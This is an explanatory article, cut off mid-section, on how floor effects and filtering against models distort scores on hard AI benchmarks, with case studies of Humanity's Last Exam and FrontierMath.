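# Floor effects in new, hard AI benchmarks and apparent sudden jumps in capability

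## How a test with a bottom and a top distorts steady progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to compare AI models. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. Some of the best-known recent benchmarks were so hard at launch that the strongest models solved almost none of the items. Scores on such a benchmark tend to stay near zero for a while and then climb quickly, which looks like a sudden jump in what AI can do. Some of that jump may be real, but some of it comes from measuring ability as a percentage and would appear even if the models improved at a steady pace.

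A model that solves almost nothing scores near a benchmark's floor, and one that solves almost everything scores near its ceiling. A moderate improvement changes the score substantially only in the middle, between the two. The floor can be above 0% and the ceiling below 100%. Random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that errors in a benchmark can keep even an excellent model below full marks. A four-option test with a wrong reference answer on one item in twenty therefore has a usable range of roughly 25% to 95%.

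### Floor and ceiling effects

The terms "floor effect" and "ceiling effect" come from psychological testing. *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects* (Liu and Wang, 2020) adopts a definition in which a floor effect occurs when a test is so difficult that a substantial share of the people taking it get the lowest possible score, and a ceiling effect occurs when it is so easy that a substantial share get the highest. Either way, nobody can tell from the scores how able those people are. For AI models, a floor effect means that a test is so hard that real differences in ability barely show in scores near zero. A ceiling effect means that the test is so easy, or so limited by faulty questions, that real differences barely show near its highest reachable score.

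Statisticians call such scores censored. A score at the floor shows only that the true level is at or below the lowest value the test can register. Liu and Wang calculate how this changes the mean and variance when true scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the floor censors the bottom 20% of scores, the observed mean is about 0.11 instead of 0, and the observed variance is about 0.69 instead of 1. A ceiling that censors the top 20% lowers the mean to about −0.11.

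The error matters most when someone wants to measure change. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) covers studies that test the same people before and after an intervention. A floor on the first test makes the starting point look better than it was, and a ceiling on the second makes the end point look worse, so each shrinks the apparent gain. Psychologists often ignore this problem. Among the articles mentioning floor or ceiling effects that Liu and Wang reviewed, 19 of the 33 that used a t-test and 35 of the 50 that used analysis of variance treated the cut-off scores as true scores. AI leaderboards do the same by default, since they show only the percentage.

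A flat line does not always hide progress, though. Liu and Wang distinguish a ceiling effect from a performance asymptote, which is the real limit of what a person can do. The same distinction applies at the bottom of the scale. If three successive models all score 1% on a hard benchmark, they may have improved a great deal in ways the benchmark cannot measure, or they may have barely improved.

### The logistic item curve

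How much a floor hides depends on the curve that links ability to score. Test theory has a standard candidate. It gives every test-taker an ability and every item a difficulty, puts the two on one scale, and lets the chance of a correct answer depend only on the gap between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing*, which uses the model to compare exam formats, gives an equivalent formula and puts the typical range of abilities and difficulties at −4 to +4, though the scale has no upper or lower limit. Ability here means an unobserved quantity that a statistician estimates from the items an AI model solves.

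When a model of ability 6 attempts an item of difficulty 4, the gap is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and P is 1/1.135, or 88%. A model of ability 4 has a gap of zero and a 50% chance of success, and a model of ability 2 has a gap of −2 and a 12% chance. If every item on a test has difficulty 4, the expected score equals P. The same calculation gives the expected scores on an easier test and a harder one.

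| Ability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Middle test (difficulty 4) | Hard test (difficulty 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73% | 5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 95% | 27% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98% | 50% |

Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next. On the middle test, these equal steps add 3, 7, 15, 23, 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points. Someone who saw only those scores would probably report a slow start, a breakthrough and a plateau.

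This happens because each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by the same number, about 2.7. Near the floor, the odds and the percentage are almost equal, so the score also grows by a factor of nearly 2.7 per unit, from 1.8% to 4.7% to 11.9%. That growth is fast, but the scores are too small for most readers to care about. In the middle, one more unit raises the score from 27% to 50%. Near the top, the share of wrong answers shrinks by almost the same factor per unit, from 11.9% to 4.7% to 1.8%, so a chart of correct answers flattens.

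A two-point rise in score can therefore represent very different amounts of progress, depending on where it falls. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) compares a rise from 98% to 100% with one from 50% to 52%. On the logistic curve, the rise from 50% to 52% takes 0.08 units of ability, while the rise from 98% to 100% would take an infinite amount, because the curve approaches 100% without reaching it. A rise from 96% to 98% is a fairer comparison, and it takes about 0.71 units, or about nine times as much as the rise from 50% to 52%.

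Percentages usually at least keep models in the right order. *To be objective in Experimental Phenomenology* compares raw scores to a distorting mirror, which keeps the head above the chest and the chest above the legs but gets the proportions wrong. Near the floor, even the order can be lost, because a benchmark has a limited number of items. Suppose the hard test in the table has 100 items and is taken by four models with abilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their expected numbers of correct answers are 0.03, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and each is more likely than not to score exactly zero. On the easy test, the same models would be expected to score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%.

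*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds this into a formal model of how benchmarks lose their value. In the model, an item separates the leading systems best when its difficulty is close to their level. Much easier items stop separating them because every system passes, and much harder items may fail to separate them because none do. The slope of the logistic curve is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that a model solves the item. The slope is 0.25 for an item the model solves half the time and about 0.018 for one it solves 1.8% of the time, so a small gain in ability moves the score on the second item about a fourteenth as much.

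### Difficulty spread

The tests in the table are artificial because all the items on each are equally hard. A real benchmark mixes easier and harder items, so each item has its own curve, centred on its own difficulty, and the curve of the whole benchmark is the average of the item curves.

When every item has the same difficulty, the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 units of ability. If the difficulties instead follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 units, the climb takes about 9 units, or roughly twice as long for a field that improves at the same pace. The nine models with abilities from 0 to 8 then score about 13%, 19%, 28%, 39%, 50%, 61%, 72%, 81% and 87%. The biggest step is 11 points instead of 23, and the weakest model scores 13% instead of 2%. A chart of these scores would look close to a straight line.

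Two benchmarks with the same average difficulty can produce different score curves for the same models. On the one with the narrower spread of difficulty, scores stay near the floor for longer and then rise more sharply. Some common ways of building a benchmark strengthen this effect. Filtering against models, which means keeping only items that current models fail, removes the easier items, and some scoring rules make the curve steeper still.

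### From a straight line to a staircase

Scores on a single test rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The public sees AI progress through a succession of tests, because researchers replace a benchmark once it is saturated, meaning that the top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes the best models from one another.

Suppose the best model's ability starts at 0 and rises by one unit every six months. Over two years, the best score on the easy test rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%. The test can now measure little further improvement, so researchers replace it with the hard one, on which the same model scores 2%. Over the next two years, the best score rises to 5%, 12%, 27% and then 50%. It reaches 98% two years later, when researchers can replace this test too.

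When ability rises steadily, the combined score on the easy and hard tests rises in steps. With each test scored out of 100, the total goes from 96 at ability 3 to 104 at ability 5. It rises only 8 points because the easy test has almost no room left for improvement and scores on the hard test have barely begun to rise. Between abilities 7 and 9, the same two-unit increase raises the total by 46 points, from 127 to 173.

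The staircase depends on how far apart the tests are in difficulty. If researchers had kept using the middle test, its score would have climbed from 27% to 73% while the other two hardly moved. The sum of all three scores rises by 22 to 27 points for each unit of ability between 0 and 8, which is close to a straight line. When researchers always move from a solved benchmark to a nearly impossible one, they drop the tests that would have measured the progress in between.

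Esposito and Zhang call the repeated replacement of tests a benchmark treadmill. One of their examples is the move from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, to its harder successor SuperGLUE. The researchers who built BIG-Bench, a later and much larger collection, said they did so partly because scores on SuperGLUE had passed the human level within eighteen months of its introduction.

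### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

If the staircase comes from the tests, it should be possible to take it apart again by estimating how hard each test is. Ho and colleagues, a group from the research organisation Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, tried this with 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is the logistic curve with one addition:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

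The method assigns each model a single capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope reflects how much the benchmark's items vary in difficulty, and it is steep when they are all about equally hard. Models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks, which lets the method compare two models that never took the same test. This overlap is needed because no single test can distinguish models at every level of capability. For example, GPT-2 was substantially better than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

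Although the fit uses no release dates, the estimated capabilities of the leading models, up to GPT-5 in 2025, rise roughly in a straight line, at about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues set the slope of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 1 by convention. At 0.55 units a year, scores on a benchmark with that slope would take about eight years to rise from 10% to 90%, and scores on a benchmark with a slope of 4 would take two. Ho and colleagues warn that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession can mislead, because an observer does not know their slopes or how their difficulties compare.

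The line is not perfectly straight. When Ho and colleagues allowed it one bend, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. This 1.95-fold acceleration is just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. Their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. A real speed-up in 2024 still seems plausible to me, partly because they cite a separate analysis of task lengths that points to a similar change that year.

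(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "A real speed-up in 2024 is still plausible, since Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis of task lengths that points to a similar change in that year.")

Floor effects are also a problem for this method. The newest and hardest benchmarks have few high scores, so most of their data lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks are.

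The ability scale is a modelling assumption. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot describe a model fully. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the images. The shape of the growth curve also depends on the scale. *Child development with the D-score*, a tutorial on measuring how infants develop, applies the Rasch model to 2,151 Dutch children, who gain about 40 points in their first year and about 20 in their second. This slowdown follows from the assumption that the curves for all milestones, such as sitting or walking, are equally steep. A different assumption would change the shape of the growth curve, and whether any such scale has natural units is an open question. The logistic arithmetic shows that steady progress can produce a steep climb in scores,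 but establishing that progress was steady in a given case takes other evidence.

### How common saturated benchmarks are

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks. They took most from developers' reports published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added others to cover neglected types, such as multilingual tests. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's statistical uncertainty to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the top five models tie and about 0.02 when the gap is twice its uncertainty.

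By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those reached 0.9. The share rose with age, from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, but that trend on its own was not statistically significant. Larger tests tended to be less saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence.

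The index measures how tightly the top models cluster, not how close they are to 100%. MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, shows the usual pattern of scores that are both close together and near 100%, with its top five models between 98.2% and 99.2% and an index of 0.92. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to keep answers out of training data, has an even higher index of 0.99, though its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead. The figure of 29 therefore counts benchmarks that had stopped separating the top models, some of which may have had plenty of room for higher scores.

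The count also depends on an unusual choice. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated uncertainty from the square root of the number of items, so the 500 problems of MATH-500 count as about 22. Using all 500 would lower its index from 0.92 to about 0.14. When they checked the effect of using the full number of items, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, so the ranking deserves more trust than the count.

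Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had an index of 0.22, near the unsaturated end. The scores of its top five models spanned 11.4 percentage points, as expected for a benchmark whose scores have left the floor but are not yet near the ceiling.

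## Humanity's Last Exam: questions kept because models failed them

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard academic questions, in January 2025. The first scores were very low, with OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models at the time, getting 8%. Fifteen months later, the best score without outside tools such as web search was 57%. Before the launch, the organisers had tried every question on o1 and several other models and rejected the ones the models could answer. This selection lowered the first scores, so the rise from 8% to 57% does not accurately measure how much the models improved.

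### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), they were attracted by prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, and the rest covers more than a hundred subjects, from law to classical ballet. Most questions ask for a short, exact answer, and the other 24% are multiple-choice.

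The organisers' software first tested each submitted question on several leading models. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question moved on only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could still move on if one model got it right, because a single success might be a lucky guess. Elsewhere, Phan and colleagues say that on multiple-choice questions the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. The two versions of the rule agree for six models and five answer options, since one success in six is 17% and guessing gives 20%.

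The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the screening. Some attempts were probably retries of the same question, because the organisers encouraged contributors to alter a question when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Human reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and helped its author improve it. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved the questions they thought good enough. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper's later version in *Nature* by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, reports 6,000 candidates at this middle stage. The 2,500 public questions and the organisers' private set came from these candidates.

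The public set was slightly larger at first, with 2,700 questions after human review, according to the official leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. By April 2025 the organisers had removed faulty questions and some whose answers were easy to find online, and had replaced part of what they removed from a reserve pool. The search for findable answers also filtered questions by model performance, since it began with questions that a model answered correctly with web search and incorrectly without it. Scores stayed about the same after these changes.

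### What filtering does to a score

Suppose a model attempts a pool of 1,000 questions. It never solves 600 of them, has a 30% chance of solving each of another 300, and has a 90% chance of solving each of the remaining 100. It should get about 90 questions right in each of the last two groups, for a score of 18%.

Removing every question the model just answered correctly leaves all 600 impossible questions, 210 from the middle group and 10 from the easy group, for a total of 820. When the same model takes this filtered test, it should solve 63 of the 210 and 9 of the 10. That is 72 out of 820, or about 9%, which is half its earlier score even though the model has not changed.

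The score does not fall to zero, because a model that fails a question once may answer it correctly on another try. A second round of filtering lowers the expected score to 6%, and six rounds lower it to 1.7%. If HLE's six text-only filter models had all found the same questions hard, their screening would have had the same effect as six rounds.

Suppose a second model is just as able. It also never solves 600 of the original questions, sometimes solves 300 and nearly always solves 100, but which questions fall into each group is unrelated to how the first model does on them. The second model therefore still scores 18% on the filtered test, and a leaderboard would show it as twice as good as the first. Real models overlap more in which questions they find hard. If half the questions were equally hard for both models and the other half were unrelated, the second model would score about 13%.

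Filtering also changes how large an improvement looks. If the first model improves until it solves the middle group 90% of the time and the easy group 99% of the time, its score on the full pool roughly doubles, from 18% to 37%. Its score on the filtered test nearly triples, from 9% to 24%, although the gain in percentage points is smaller.

### Why the launch scores were low but not zero

Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the correct answers that remain to noise, since a model may guess correctly one time and not the next. They chose to keep such questions rather than filter more strictly. Some randomness was unavoidable because OpenAI does not let users turn it off in o1.

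Their appendix suggests two more reasons. First, reviewers edited questions after the models had failed them. They were instructed to fix mathematical formatting and turn images into text where possible, with a note that both changes often help models find the answer. Second, the organisers changed the automatic grader from GPT-4o during screening to o3-mini in the final evaluation.

Multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the benchmark, also create a floor. If they all had five options, random guessing would score nearly 5% on the whole benchmark, and more options would lower that score. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%, so three of the four models that screened every question did no better overall than a program that guessed among five options and left all the other questions blank. Filtering can push a model's score below chance because the questions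 most likely to pass the filter are those with a wrong option that models tend to choose.

Phan and colleagues warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". Sampling error is part of the reason. The margins of error are ±0.6 points for GPT-4o and ±0.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their ranges just touch. A larger test would narrow these margins, but even a difference well outside them could arise because one model's failures overlapped more with those of the filter models, as with the two equally able models above.

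### Testing the account on the launch scores

If filtering lowered the scores, models that were not used for it should score higher than equally able models that were. The launch results include four models from each group. Two of the models not used for filtering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, could not read images, so the fair comparison is on text-only questions. Here, a reasoning model is one that works through intermediate steps before it answers.

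| Model | Used in the filter | Reasoning model | Text-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | No | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | No | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | Yes | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Yes | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | Yes | 13.4% |

The models outside the filter averaged 7.9%, against 4.8% for the filter models. This is weak evidence that being outside the filter helped, because three of the four models outside it were reasoning models, compared with one of the four filter models. Grok 2, the only non-reasoning model outside the filter, had no visible advantage and scored below two of the filter models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

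DeepSeek-R1 and o1 are the best pair to compare, since most people at the time considered them roughly equal. R1 scored 0.7 points higher, which is within its 1.2-point margin of error. R1's higher score fits the filtering account, but the gap is much smaller than the doubling in the invented example.

The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It scored well above o1 in mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and physics (15.3% against 6.9%), but below o1 in the humanities (5.2% against 8.8%). It may simply have been better at mathematics, but it may also have gained from facing mathematics questions chosen because o1 had failed them. There is some evidence for the second effect in o1's own scores, which were oddly similar across subjects. They fell between 6.9% and 10% in seven of the eight subject groups, as we would expect if the filter had removed most of the questions o1 could answer in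 every field. This evidence is weak because some groups had only a hundred or so questions.

However, a model that played no part in the filter could still score near the floor. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives Claude 4 Sonnet, which was released after HLE, a score of 7.8%, level with o1.

The most likely explanation is that the filter lowered launch scores almost as much for models not used in the screening as for those that were. A text-only question was kept only if six models from three companies failed it, and models that learn from similar data tend to get the same questions right.

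### The climb from 8% to above 50%

The table lists the best-known scores without tools. The first three come from the *Nature* version of the paper, the fourth from an article published by the University of Sydney (2026), and the fifth from a web page titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*, which summarises Anthropic's model card. The last column gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the logistic curve, this equals the model's ability if every question has a difficulty of zero.

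| Date | Model | Score without tools | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | −2.44 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | −1.29 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | −1.08 |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.3% | −0.48 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | +0.27 |

Filtering could have inflated only the first step, because o1 was used to filter the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro was not. If filtering halved o1's score, the fair starting point would be 16%, and the step to 21.6% would shrink from about 14 points to 6. But DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the filtering, scored 8.5%, which suggests that the correction should be smaller. Even measured from o3-mini's 13.4%, the highest launch score among models not used in the filtering, the rise by April 2026 is more than 40 points. Most of the climb must therefore come from changes in the models after the launch.

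The rise in scores may not all reflect greater ability. The questions are public, and the *Nature* version lists later models separately because their developers had access to the questions. The University of Sydney article argues that developers tune their models to do well on leaderboards. The private questions exist to detect this, since a model that had merely learned the public questions would do worse on the private ones. But Scale Labs does not publish scores on the private set, so outsiders cannot check how much of the rise came from such tuning.

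Since April 2026, scores on the original questions have changed little. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a results page from an independent testing firm, listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% in August. In late November, the top score on the official leaderboard was 54.8% (±1.9 points), and the next was 46.5%. These scores don't prove that progress stopped, because testers use different settings and no leaderboard includes every model. Errors in HLE's reference answers also keep the highest reachable score below 100%.

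### Scores with tools

The exam measures something different when a model can search the web and run code, particularly because the organisers chose questions that are hard to look up. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists partly because the official leaderboard and many others concentrate on models without tools. Zoom also warns against comparing results on all 2,500 questions with results on the text-only ones.

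Access to tools can raise scores substantially. In the February 2026 results collected in Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE*, Kimi K2.5 scored 31.5% without tools and 51.8% with them. GLM-5 went from 30.5% to 50.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 25.1% to 40.8%. If one month's score was measured without tools and the next month's with them, a reader could see a jump of about 20 points even if the model had not changed.

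Scores with tools rose early in 2026 and then levelled off. AI Stats' *humanitys last exam*, which gathers developers' own figures, lists 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March, 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April and 64.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic let Claude Mythos Preview search the web, fetch pages and run code. To keep it from looking up the answers, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss HLE and had Claude Opus 4.6 read the transcripts and mark as wrong any answer taken from such a source.

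Tools added 8 points to Claude Mythos Preview's score, compared with 20 for Kimi K2.5. On the log-odds scale the gains were 0.33 and 0.85, so the shape of the percentage scale does not fully explain the difference. A stronger model may need to look things up less. The two developers also used different tools and safeguards, so the comparison is rough.

### The forecast of 50% by the end of 2025

Phan and colleagues observed that models had quickly gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on HLE by the end of 2025. The matching passage in the *Nature* version of the paper, published in January 2026, omits this forecast.

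The forecast was slightly too optimistic for models without tools. The best score on the leaderboard in January 2026 was Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 38.3%, about 12 points short of 50%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest* (2026) reports that the best score on 12 February was 48.4%, from Gemini 3 Deep Think, but does not specify whether the model used tools. Claude Mythos Preview had passed 50% without tools by 7 April, a little over three months after the forecast date.

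The 12-point miss corresponds to a short delay because scores near the middle of the scale change quickly. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the log-odds in the table rose by about 2.2 a year. At that pace, going from 38.3% to 50% takes less than three months. If the best score at the end of 2025 had been 5% and the forecast 17%, the same 12-point shortfall would have meant a delay of more than seven months.

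### Why the climb was gradual

HLE scores rose quickly, though more gradually than in the most abrupt cases, where scores went from the benchmark's floor to near its ceiling within months. At 2.2 units of log-odds a year, a score takes about two years to go from 10% to 90%. No single model release moved the score across the whole middle of the range. The largest step in the table is 18.5 points, and the score passed through the twenties, thirties and forties.

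Questions that vary widely in difficulty would produce this pattern, and data on individual questions suggest that HLE's do. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tested a range of models on HLE's 513 text-only multiple-choice questions and analysed the 29 models with nearly complete answers. All 29 failed the same 85 questions. The paper fitted a logistic curve to each of the other 428, with a separate difficulty and slope for each question.

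The estimated difficulties run from −2.06 to 5.67, a range of 7.7 units. The abilities of the middle 80% of models fall between −1.14 and −0.26, a range of less than one unit. Because the questions vary much more in difficulty than the models do in ability, each improvement in ability lets a model answer a few more questions, while many others remain much too hard. The log-odds in the table, which treat all questions as equally hard, would then understate how much the models improved.

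Sharma and colleagues also calculated that these questions measure ability most precisely at −0.35 on the ability scale, close to most of the models they tested. Precision drops sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest models were. Few questions have difficulties just above those models' ability, so further gains in ability should add fewer points than earlier gains did. This would be consistent with the flat scores since April 2026, although faulty reference answers would have a similar effect.

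These estimates are rough. Twenty-nine models are very few for fitting 428 curves, and Sharma and colleagues found that the exact values changed when they reran the calculation from different random starting points. The questions they used make up about a fifth of HLE and are all multiple-choice, so lucky guesses make it harder to tell hard questions from easy ones.

A second collection, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam*, covers more of the benchmark in less depth. It has answers from 19 models to 1,792 questions, with data for 39% of the combinations. The lab displays six questions from across the difficulty range. Among models with data, the success rate was 0% on three of them and 44%, 78% and 100% on the others. The 78% question is about incense patterns that Japanese tradition links to chapters of *The Tale of Genji*. The examples confirm that HLE contains some questions that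 most of these models could solve and others that none could. However, six chosen examples cannot show how common each level of difficulty is, and some of the rates are based on very few models.

The filter removed easy questions but set no upper limit on difficulty, so the remaining questions ranged widely. It kept questions that o1 would have solved on its next attempt along with questions that no model would solve for years. The questions are also hard for different reasons. One is about how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, another requires a long calculation in category theory, and a third requires identifying the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew. An advance in mathematical reasoning would help models answer the second but probably not the first.

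Sharma and colleagues found less separation between subjects than these examples suggest. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, no more than expected if HLE measured a single general ability. Model rankings, however, varied between subjects somewhat more than expected from a single ability. Even if HLE does measure a single ability, scores can rise gradually as long as the questions differ enough in difficulty.

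Scores on HLE-Diamond, a newer version of HLE, do not continue the earlier series because the questions are different. It is a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same organisers, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original HLE with it in its index of model performance in October 2026. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's description of its methods, specifies that models take it without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. In September, the organisers had also released HLE-Rolling, an updated version in which they replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. This should push scores down again.

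On HLE-Diamond, the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both score 78% on the reasoning half. On the knowledge half, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. The overall score averages the two halves, though reasoning scores are approaching their ceiling and knowledge scores are still in the middle of their range. Scores on a benchmark made only of the reasoning questions would probably have risen faster and looked more like a jump.

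## FrontierMath: from under 2% to 98% in under two years

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI added in 2025 and corrected in 2026. The two figures come from different problems, and the software, the computing limits and the way of running the models also changed between the two tests. Most of the rise is real, but some of the best-known jumps came partly from changed settings, and others were too small to tell apart from chance.

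### Problems, tiers and scoring

Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private so that models cannot learn the answers from the internet. According to Epoch AI's results page for the first version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days. That version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. The scores exclude the 12 public problems, which leaves 290 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 in Tier 4.

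A model works on FrontierMath inside a harness, the software that sets its prompts, tools and limits. The model can reason at length and run Python code, then submits a short program that returns its answer. Answers are typically large integers or complicated exact expressions, so guessing scores about 0%, without the higher floor that multiple-choice questions create in Humanity's Last Exam.

Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* explains that a correct final answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. A model that completes most of a solution therefore scores the same as one that makes no progress. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) includes a crude calculation in which a problem takes ten steps and the AI has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It would solve the problem about once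 in a thousand attempts. If its chance at each step rose to 80%, it would succeed 11% of the time.

The rule can also make credit too easy to earn, because nobody has to approve the reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the Tier 4 problems, found that models had solved both with numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

The first three tiers differ in level, and their shares changed early on. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*

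| Tier | Approximate level | Share in November 2024 set | Share in February 2025 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undergraduate | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | Graduate | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | Research | 25% | 40% |

A mixture like this makes scores rise more gradually as ability increases. Suppose Tiers 1, 2 and 3 had difficulties of 2, 4 and 6 on the logistic scale, and every Tier 4 problem had a difficulty of 8. On the February set, models of ability 2, 4 and 6 would score about 15%, 42% and 75%. Going from 10% to 90% would take 5.9 units of ability, compared with 4.4 on Tier 4 alone. The model that scored 42% on the mixture would score only 2% on Tier 4. Scores also depend on each tier's share of the problems, so the same model would have scored 50% on the November set.

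The tier labels are only a rough guide to difficulty, as Epoch AI found when it held a competition at MIT. Eight teams of four or five people had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems, 70% of them from Tier 3. The average team solved 19%, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. Epoch AI then reweighted o4-mini's results to match the tier shares of the full benchmark and got about 37%, but o4-mini had scored only 19% on the full benchmark. The competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems may have been easier than others with the same label.

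### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and also competes on it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but a held-out set. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder, which it got only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who contributed had not known that OpenAI was the funder.

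Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives later, more exact figures. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI holds out the other 20.

If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do better on the problems OpenAI has than on the held-out ones. GPT-5.2 Pro, tested in January 2026, solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems available to OpenAI and 10 of the 20 held-out ones. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the held-out Tier 4 problems and 25% on those available to OpenAI. On Tiers 1 to 3, it scored 42% on the held-out problems and 52% on the others, but Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. This is decent evidence that access did not inflate the 2026 scores. It does not show whether access inflated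 o3's first result, which came before Epoch AI had finished assembling the held-out set.

### Two scores for o3

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Four months later, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

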